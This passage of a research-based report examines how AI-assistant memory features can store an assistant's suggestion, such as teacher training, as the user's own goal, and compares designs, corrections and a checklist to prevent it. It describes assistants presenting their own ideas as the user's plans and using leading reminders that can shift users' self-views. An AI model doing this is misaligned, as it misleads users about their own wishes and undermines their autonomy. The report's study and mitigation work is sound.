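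The probability example leaves out this possibility because it assumes the goal doesn't change. If the reminder makes someone want to teach, their next "yes" is true and is good evidence of what they want now. But it doesn't show what they wanted before the assistant brought up teaching, which an evaluator needs to know to measure influence.

A four-week field study shows how hard this can be to judge. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 60 adults a stress-management chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. For half of them, the chatbot also had data on sleep, heart rate and activity from a smart ring. People in the ring group said they had gained insight into their stress signals, and they used slightly more words about the body in their chats (1.76% of all words, compared with 1.45%). The chatbot had been talking to them about their bodies, so they may have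 come to understand themselves better or picked up its way of describing them, and probably did some of both. Wearing a ring could also have had this effect, and the researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random. The ring at least provides measurements to compare with what people say, but nothing similar exists for a wish to become a teacher.

Interpretations of someone's character may be even harder to check than plans. Dash and colleagues give an example of a ChatGPT memory that describes a user as afraid of failure, particularly when making big career decisions. If an assistant suggested this about someone and later mentioned it as a known fact, that person could probably think of an occasion that fits.

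The most useful self-report for an evaluator is one from before the assistant first raised the subject, such as an earlier message or a questionnaire filled in before people start using the memory. Later questions should be asked outside the chat, and the evaluator needs to know which reminders each person had seen by then. Neutral reminders would make future answers more informative, but they can't correct an answer that someone has already given to a leading one. Behaviour is also imperfect evidence. Paying for a course is strong evidence that a person now wants to teach, but they may have paid because of the reminders.

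### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

People do notice false claims about themselves. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users described correcting their AI companions. One companion inferred from a user's frequent disclosures that the user wanted a listener rather than a guide, and the user objected: "I do not need him to be a listener." Another user complained that the AI treated them as introverted in every situation, but said explicit corrections could help. Interviews can only reveal the errors that users noticed, so they don't show how many went unchallenged.

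Correction seems to work well when it happens. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, participants hardly changed their opinions after correcting a false answer. Bensal and colleagues' simulated conversations suggest that retraction also helps with the system's later answers, since it greatly reduced the influence of a stored belief on them.

A user who agrees with a reminder may also have thought it over and decided the assistant's idea was good. People don't seem to adopt AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships, and another in which few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

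Laboratory effects may also fade or fail to appear elsewhere. The shifts that Strandberg and colleagues measured were clearly smaller after a week, and they mention an experiment with faces in which the effect was gone by then. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the political version in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident in altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change. A false account may therefore feel partly wrong even to people who don't object to it.

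The full sequence would also be much rarer than its first step. If an extractor stores 13% of unadopted suggestions as the user's views, the assistant later mentions half of those, and users leave half of the mentions uncorrected, only about 3% of the suggestions reach that point. Both one-half rates are guesses. Repetition could matter more than any of these rates, because the experiments gave false feedback once, while an assistant can repeat a wrong record for months. Repetition might strengthen the effect, but it would also give the user many chances to notice the mistake.

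Only a study that follows people using an assistant with memory over time could settle whether a wrong record changes how they see themselves, and no study measuring this has turned up. Akbulut and colleagues come closest in design. They randomly assigned 992 people to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of earlier conversations, or one with answers from a questionnaire, and had them discuss relationships with it on five consecutive days. Several changes in how people saw and used the chatbot came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Without a comparison group, researchers studying memory could therefore mistake growing familiarity for an effect of the memory. Akbulut and colleagues didn't plant or track wrong records, and they describe effects on how users see themselves as "largely unexamined".

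Two smaller studies don't fill the gap. Over ten daily sessions, *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) asked 24 students about things like their comfort with self-disclosure and how well the agent seemed to remember them. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed users of a companion agent for 14 days and looked at whether their corrections persisted. These users' messages got about 4% shorter each day, which would make them over 40% shorter by the end. If users of other assistants also write shorter messages over time, a growing share of their replies may be as hard to interpret as a bare "yes".

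A direct test could start with wrong records that already exist in the accounts of people who agree to take part. The researchers would correct the records of a random half of participants immediately and the rest at the end of the study. Participants would have to agree in advance to a possible delay. Everyone would answer questions about their goals outside the chat after a week, a month and three months. If people with uncorrected records claimed the wrongly recorded goals as their own more often, the records would be the likely cause. The study would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who claimed those goals.

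## How to prevent and correct wrong attribution

Builders don't have to wait for such a study, because a false record like "User wants to become a teacher" leads to answers based on a mistake even if it never changes what the user wants. They can limit what the extractor reads, store where each record came from, word reminders more carefully and make corrections easier. Each option has a drawback, and hardly anyone has measured how much misattribution any of them prevents.

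### Which messages the extractor reads

An extractor that receives only the user's messages can't copy a suggestion directly from the assistant. In the teacher transcript, its input would be a complaint about a job and the question "Interesting, how long does that take?", which provide no basis for mentioning teaching. The protection is weaker when users repeat the assistant's words, as in "Teacher training, hm", but it is easy to implement and check.

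An extractor that reads only the user's messages may miss decisions made in short answers, or infer them without enough evidence. If the assistant offers to compare three courses and the user writes "yes, let's do that", the reply alone doesn't show what the user agreed to.

User-only extraction also loses the assistant's corrections. Suppose a user writes that all teachers need a master's degree, and the assistant explains that this isn't true where the user lives. The memory would keep the mistaken belief without the correction. In Bensal and colleagues' tests, models agreed with stored mistakes less often when the memory included the assistant's turns.

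Memory systems can also lose the assistant's useful answers. *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, including 56 about something the assistant had said earlier. A plain search of the old conversations answered all 56 correctly. Mem0, EverOS and MemOS, which rely on extracted memories, answered between 61% and 73% correctly. The researchers' own system, also called Reglos, scored 98%. Its extracted facts also come mostly from the user, but it keeps excerpts of the raw conversation beside them.

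A builder could therefore limit the records to what the user said and leave the assistant's answers in a searchable transcript. But the benchmark tested recall, not whether the systems attributed statements correctly. The last column of the next table is also an inference from how each design works.

| Design | "Yes, let's do that" | Assistant's answers and corrections | Risk of misattribution |
|---|---|---|---|
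| User's messages only | Often unclear | Lost | Low, unless the user repeats the suggestion |
| Both sides, but records only about the user | Clear | Mostly lost | High, because the extractor has to drop a suggestion or rephrase it as a fact about the user |
| Both sides, with a speaker label on each record | Clear | Kept | Depends on whether the labels are right and reach the answering model |
| User's messages for records, plus a searchable transcript | Clear after a search | Kept in the transcript | Low in the records, but a search can return a misleading fragment |

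Mem0 has tried more than one way to prevent wrong attribution. Its older code had separate prompts for memories about the user and about the agent, according to an early review of the code by the Commonplace project. MemoryPlugin's *The Field Guide to AI Memory* quotes the warning in the user prompt: "YOU WILL BE PENALIZED IF YOU INCLUDE INFORMATION FROM ASSISTANT OR SYSTEM MESSAGES." To explain the warning, the guide distinguishes a memory that someone recommended a restaurant to the user from a memory that the user said they love it.

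On 14 April 2026, Mem0 replaced its extraction process, according to its release notes, *SDK & Tools*. Commonplace's review of 30 May found that the new prompt has the model extract memories from both the user's and the assistant's messages and label each one with its source. The new version no longer updates or deletes old memories automatically, so a false record about teaching can't erase a true one about accounting. But the false record stays in the memory even after the user has contradicted it, unless someone removes it.

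A speaker label helps only if the answering model receives it. According to the release notes, Mem0's functions for reading and searching memories didn't return the label until 24 June. For about ten weeks after the redesign, an application that used these functions could have stored the assistant's suggestion under the right speaker but passed it to the answering model without the label. There doesn't seem to be a published test of how often the label is correct.

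The extractor's prompt can include examples of what to leave out, whichever turns the extractor reads. Mem0 recommends including examples where the correct output is an empty list, and regularly spot-checking stored memories. The second half of the teacher transcript would make a good example, because the assistant makes a suggestion and the user only asks about its length, which adds no new fact about the user's goals.

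For most chat assistants, the best compromise is probably to let the extractor read both sides of the conversation but require it to quote the user for every goal, preference or belief it records. A second model or a person can then check each entry against its quotation. The quotation alone doesn't prove the entry is right, because the extractor could cite a user's "Interesting" as evidence that they want what the assistant suggested.

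### What a record should store

Reglos stores each fact with the identifiers of its source messages, when the fact holds and when the system learned it. A perspective field records whether it is the user's own belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. Reglos never rewrites a fact's text. If the user changes their mind, the system closes the old fact and adds a new one, so "asked about" can't gradually become "wants" in the stored facts. That shift could still happen in the user's profile, which a model rewrites every night.

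*REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that helps people with memory problems recall conversations. Each record has seven parts: the time, the speaker, the exact words, a model's summary of them, the summary's embedding, a set of names, tags and task details, and a pointer to the place in the transcript. Anyone who doubts the summary can read the original words in the same record.

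This format would work for chats if builders stored the user's reply together with the assistant's suggestion. REMORA discards passages that contain only greetings, acknowledgements or repairs (where speakers fix a misunderstanding). In a chat memory, an "okay" or a "no, I meant something else" may be the only evidence of what the user thought of a suggestion.

*Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that checks a possible memory before storing it. A separate decision model estimates the probability that the user has plainly stated a lasting fact about themselves or asked the assistant to remember something. The system adds the fact to the user's profile only if that probability is at least 0.8. In the paper's example, a user who usually spends forty dollars on snacks wants to spend sixty "only tonight". The assistant stores the forty-dollar figure as a lasting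 fact and keeps the sixty-dollar figure with that evening's task.

The same rule would separate ideas that a user accepted for one task from goals they adopted. "Interesting, how long does that take?" should fail the check, while "I'm applying for the September course" should pass. But the system will miss goals that users only imply, and perhaps some that they accept with a bare "yes". The 0.8 is only the model's own confidence, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the stored facts are right. A team would have to measure the actual share itself.

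The table compares what the four systems store and what their developers have tested.

| System | Who said it | Exact words | Test of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, since April 2026 | Label on each memory | Not recoverable from the default records | None found |
| Reglos | Perspective field | Identifiers of the source messages | None that isolates the field |
| REMORA | Speaker label | Stored with a transcript pointer | None yet |
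| Jarvis | Profile accepts only the speaker's own statements | Link to the events behind each record | Speed of the check, not its accuracy |

Jawaid and colleagues say they haven't yet measured REMORA's retrieval or how faithful its answers are. Jarvis's check takes about 0.3 seconds, and its memory did much better than a rival's on 80 questions about earlier conversations. But those questions, which Wang, Cai and colleagues took from an existing benchmark, test recall, so a system could answer all of them and still store wishes the user never had.

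Reglos provides some indirect evidence that a source field isn't enough. Its benchmark includes 522 four-option questions about preferences held by someone other than the user. Reglos answered 35% correctly and the other memory systems at most 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Yang and colleagues explain that the extractor stores a sister's or a colleague's preference as the user's, and every later step relies on that record. The source messages are stored but not consulted when they would help.

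Reglos had scored only 21% on these questions before the researchers added a label for whose life each exchange describes, a note naming the owner of each detail, a trained search model and a check of candidate answers. The improvement is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the labels contributed. The changes also add two model calls for every exchange Reglos stores and an average of 4.5 for every question it answers.

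None of the four systems has a field for how the user responded to the assistant's ideas. A speaker label identifies who raised an idea, but not whether the user rejected it, asked about it or took it up with enthusiasm.

### What happens when the source is gone

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether a model can correct a wrong memory after the evidence behind it has disappeared. In one task, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. A planted note gives the pens subtotal as $27, so the model gets a total of $55 instead of $46. A new session then starts with one short memory of the first, and the user says the pens subtotal is wrong.

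When the memory contained only the wrong total, neither of the two main models ever recovered the right one. When it contained the list of items, they recovered the right total in 99% to 100% of trials. Padding the total-only memory with filler until it was at least as long as the one with the list didn't help, so the difference came from the memory's content, not its length.

Storing the wrong total also led to more errors than storing nothing. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 both declined to answer. With the wrong total in memory, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both situations when the output format allowed it, but when it required a number, they returned the wrong total 72% to 100% of the time. A required "career goal" field in a user profile could similarly lead an extractor to fill in a goal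 the user never stated, so such fields should accept "unknown".

These main results come from arithmetic, where the right total follows from a list of prices. A person's wishes can't be inferred from a transcript with the same certainty, but the transcript does show what the person said. If the memory contains only "User wants to become a teacher", a model can't check that record against the user's words.

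A user can also supply the right answer by saying "I don't want to teach". In Kwon's tests, giving the correct value corrected the answer for two of three models, even without the source. The third, Claude Opus, used the new value in only 22% of trials and otherwise declined to answer. The source matters most when an auditor or another model does the checking, or when the user no longer remembers the conversation.

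A model can still make errors when its memory keeps the evidence beside a wrong conclusion. The smaller model recovered the right total in 95% of trials when the memory contained both the items and a wrong total, and in 100% when it contained only the items. This is a reason to replace the false sentence in the teacher record rather than just attach a note to it.

### The teacher record in full

A better version of the teacher record could look like this, with invented dates.

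| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | After the assistant suggested teacher training, the user asked how long it takes. |
| Originator | Assistant |
| Uptake | Explored |
| Assistant's words | "You could train as a teacher." |
| User's words | "Interesting, how long does that take?" |
| Date | 12 March 2026 |
| Source | Links to both messages |
| Status | Current; not a goal |
| Replaces | Nothing |

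The statement has to be accurate without the other fields, because a later step may pass on only the text. Mem0's missing labels show how easily that can happen. If a record stores "User wants to become a teacher" with "originator: assistant" in a separate column, a search that returns only the sentence would again attribute the assistant's suggestion to the user.

Suppose the user writes on 20 April, "I'm going to do it. I'm applying for the September course." The system should then add a second record with this quotation and date, the assistant still listed as the originator, and the uptake *adopted as a lasting goal*. The first record's status changes to "superseded", but it stays on file so that an auditor can see what the user had said at each point. If the user had written "No, I'd hate standing in front of a class", the new record would have the uptake *rejected*.

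The safest rule for merging records is to combine two only if they have the same originator and uptake. If a summary has to include both "User enjoys coaching" and the March record, the system should write a separate sentence for each, since a single sentence would have to give both ideas the same standing.

Full records take up more space, but the answering model usually needs only the statement, the date and the status. The quotations and links stay in the database until someone asks for them.

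Privacy is the bigger drawback of storing quotations. A quotation may reveal more than a summary would, and it may include what the user said about other people. In a survey for REMORA, 46 of 50 people were at least slightly concerned about a system that stores their conversations. Linking to the transcript instead avoids storing a second copy, but the link stops working when the user deletes the chat. The system could then delete the record as well, or mark it as unverifiable and stop using it for claims about the user's goals.

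### Using a record without leading the user

A model can still answer wrongly when its record is accurate. Yang and colleagues traced 159 of Reglos's wrong answers during development and found that in 31% of them the model had the evidence it needed but chose the wrong option. Adding instructions on how to use the memory, such as not to treat other people's preferences as the user's and not to use outdated ones, raised the competing systems' scores by 3 to 6 percentage points.

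A builder could add a rule that an assistant's suggestion counts as the user's goal only if its uptake is recorded as *adopted*. Nobody seems to have tested this rule, but it would add only one line to the prompt.

The wording of a reminder matters as well. Compare these ways of bringing up the March conversation:

| Wording | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| "Since you want to teach, would evening courses suit you?" | That the user has the goal |
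| "Are you still planning to become a teacher?" | That the user once had the plan |
| "I suggested teaching in March; is that still of interest?" | That the user was interested at the time |
| "I suggested teaching in March, and you asked how long it takes. Should I include it, or leave it out?" | Nothing beyond what both sides said |

The third wording is much better than the first, because it shows the user whose idea teaching was and makes it easy to say no. But "still" slightly overstates the transcript, since people write "interesting" about many things that don't interest them. The fourth wording avoids this but is longer.

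Often the assistant shouldn't mention the record. A user who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't need to hear that the assistant once suggested teaching, and repeated reminders of old suggestions would soon become tiresome. Asking about the idea makes sense when the answer would change what the assistant does next and the user hasn't yet adopted it. If the user asks for career advice, the assistant can first ask what they have in mind and mention teaching only if they want more options, so that it hears their own view before repeating its suggestion.

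Confirming a goal with the user is more important when the assistant is about to act on it, for example by filling in an application or paying a deposit. Jarvis has a similar rule for running tasks. If the decision model isn't confident about what the user meant, the system leaves existing tasks unchanged, and a second model either answers or asks a specific question.

A leading question can get users to confirm a misattribution. When asked "Shall I remember that you want to become a teacher?", someone who wants to get on with the conversation may just say "sure", and the system would then record the misattribution as confirmed. A better prompt lets the user choose whether to save teaching as a goal, save it as an idea the assistant suggested, or save nothing.

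The record should store the question with the answer, so that a later reader can see what a "yes" referred to. For example, if the user says "yes" to evening courses, the record should add a preference about times but not change whether the user is recorded as having taken up teaching.

### What users can see and change

Monteiro and colleagues note that the memory pages of the large platforms let people read and delete stored memories. Gemini's Memory summary also lets people edit them. Reading the list helps, but a user who has forgotten the conversation may keep a wrong entry such as "User wants to become a teacher" because it looks plausible. Users need to see the messages behind each entry. Researchers could trace ChatGPT's saved memories to earlier messages in exported data, but few people will request an export to check one entry.

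Users can also have trouble knowing what to delete. Deleting a chat doesn't remove ChatGPT's saved memories or Claude's topics. OpenAI advises deleting the chat where the user first shared a memory, but the user never shared a misattributed goal, so they would have to find the chat in which the assistant suggested it.

The deletion rules for ChatGPT and for Claude's older daily synthesis cover switching off a setting or deleting a whole chat, but they don't cover what happens to a derived summary when a user corrects one sentence and keeps the chat.

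Companies often change their assistants' memory and summary features, so a reviewer should test them directly. The reviewer can have the assistant suggest an unusual career, check whether it appears in the memory, correct it there and look at every summary the product shows. The next day, the reviewer can start a new chat and ask a neutral question about their own plans. If the assistant describes that career as the reviewer's plan, the correction didn't reach every copy.

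A correction can fail because the system misreads it. An early version of Reglos took requests to forget as requests to remember. When a user wrote "please forget that I take sertraline", the extractor stored the medicine with extra emphasis. The system failed all nine development questions on forgetting. Yang and colleagues then changed it to mark the fact as expired and record the request itself, and it passed eight of the nine and 12 of 14 others. An extractor could misread "I never said I wanted to teach" in the same way.

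Mem0 can bring back an older memory after a user deletes the one that replaced it. For example, if "User decided against teaching" replaced "User wants to become a teacher", deleting the newer memory could leave the user's record worse than before. Since May 2026, developers have been able to delete the whole chain of memories at once, but this option is off by default.

REMORA originally kept its records in three separate databases, and a deletion that failed in one of them left the memory searchable. Jawaid and colleagues moved everything into a single database, where one operation removes a record along with its embedding, tags, links to other records and any references to it in earlier answers. But when a record is corrected, the system keeps the earlier version, and searches treat both versions as one record.

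Even a completely deleted record may come back if the chat still exists, because the extractor could read the chat again and make the same mistake. A note such as "User does not have this goal" prevents that, but it keeps the subject on record, and someone who asks an assistant to forget a medical condition may not want any trace of it.

Separate buttons for "This is wrong" and "Forget this" therefore make sense. The first would replace the record and keep a note of the correction. The second would remove the record and the note, and offer to delete the source messages so that the system can't extract the record again.

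### How people reacted to the evidence

Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to rate 215 inferences that a research tool had drawn about them from their chats. The participants could see the messages behind the inferences. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and 22 (10%) as both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and were mostly curious rather than upset.

Some of these errors resemble misattribution. One participant pasted a job description into a chat, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about the participant. Another objected that the tool had treated a single request as a habit: "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time."

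Participants used the source messages to tell whether the tool had misread the context or made something up. They then decided which claims to correct because they were wrong, and which to restrict because they could stay in the system but shouldn't be available to, for instance, advertisers. Some also wanted information from a single task to expire when the task was over, which would suit most suggestions a user accepts only for that task.

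The 10% isn't an error rate for ChatGPT's memory, because the inferences came from the researchers' tool and each participant rated only 12 of them, six that the participant had picked because they stood out and six that the tool had picked as sensitive. The tool also read only the users' own messages, so it couldn't have mistaken the assistant's suggestions for theirs. A chat memory needs to show the assistant's message as well as the user's. For the teacher record, a panel that shows only the user's side would display "Interesting, how long does that take?" and leave the user wondering what "that" was.

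Monteiro and colleagues suggest letting users accept or reject each new inference before the system uses it, but they acknowledge that this takes effort. Users who see too many of these requests will probably start accepting inferences without reading them. It seems more reasonable to ask only about goals, beliefs and sensitive subjects, and to let everything else wait until the user opens the memory page.

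### Acceptance checklist

A builder or reviewer can run these checks before a memory feature goes live, and again after any change to the prompts or the model.

| Check | The system passes if |
|---|---|
| Log the exact text that the extractor receives. | Every message has the right speaker label. |
| Let the user ignore, acknowledge, question or reject a suggestion. | No record presents the suggestion as the user's goal, preference or belief. |
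| Let the user adopt a suggestion, including with a short "yes, the second one, that's what I want to do". | The memory stores the right goal and names the assistant as its originator. |
| Open any record of a goal, preference or belief. | It has a date, an uptake label, the user's words and a link to the messages on both sides. |
| Read the statement without its other fields. | It is still accurate. |
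| Log the prompt for a later answer. | The wording or a label shows which ideas came from the assistant. |
| Run several updates, merges and profile rewrites. | "Asked about" hasn't become "wants", and no originator has disappeared. |
| Ask for advice on a subject the assistant once raised. | The assistant doesn't call its suggestion the user's plan, and any question it asks leaves room for a "no". |
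| Answer "yes" to a practical question about the suggestion. | The uptake of the suggestion itself doesn't change. |
| Correct a wrong record, then start a new chat and rerun the extractor. | The error doesn't return in a record, a summary or an answer. |
| Use "forget" on a record. | The record, its copies and the older versions behind it are gone. |
| Compare scripted conversations before and after the change. | The per-suggestion rate has fallen, and the memory still stores the goals that users state or adopt. |
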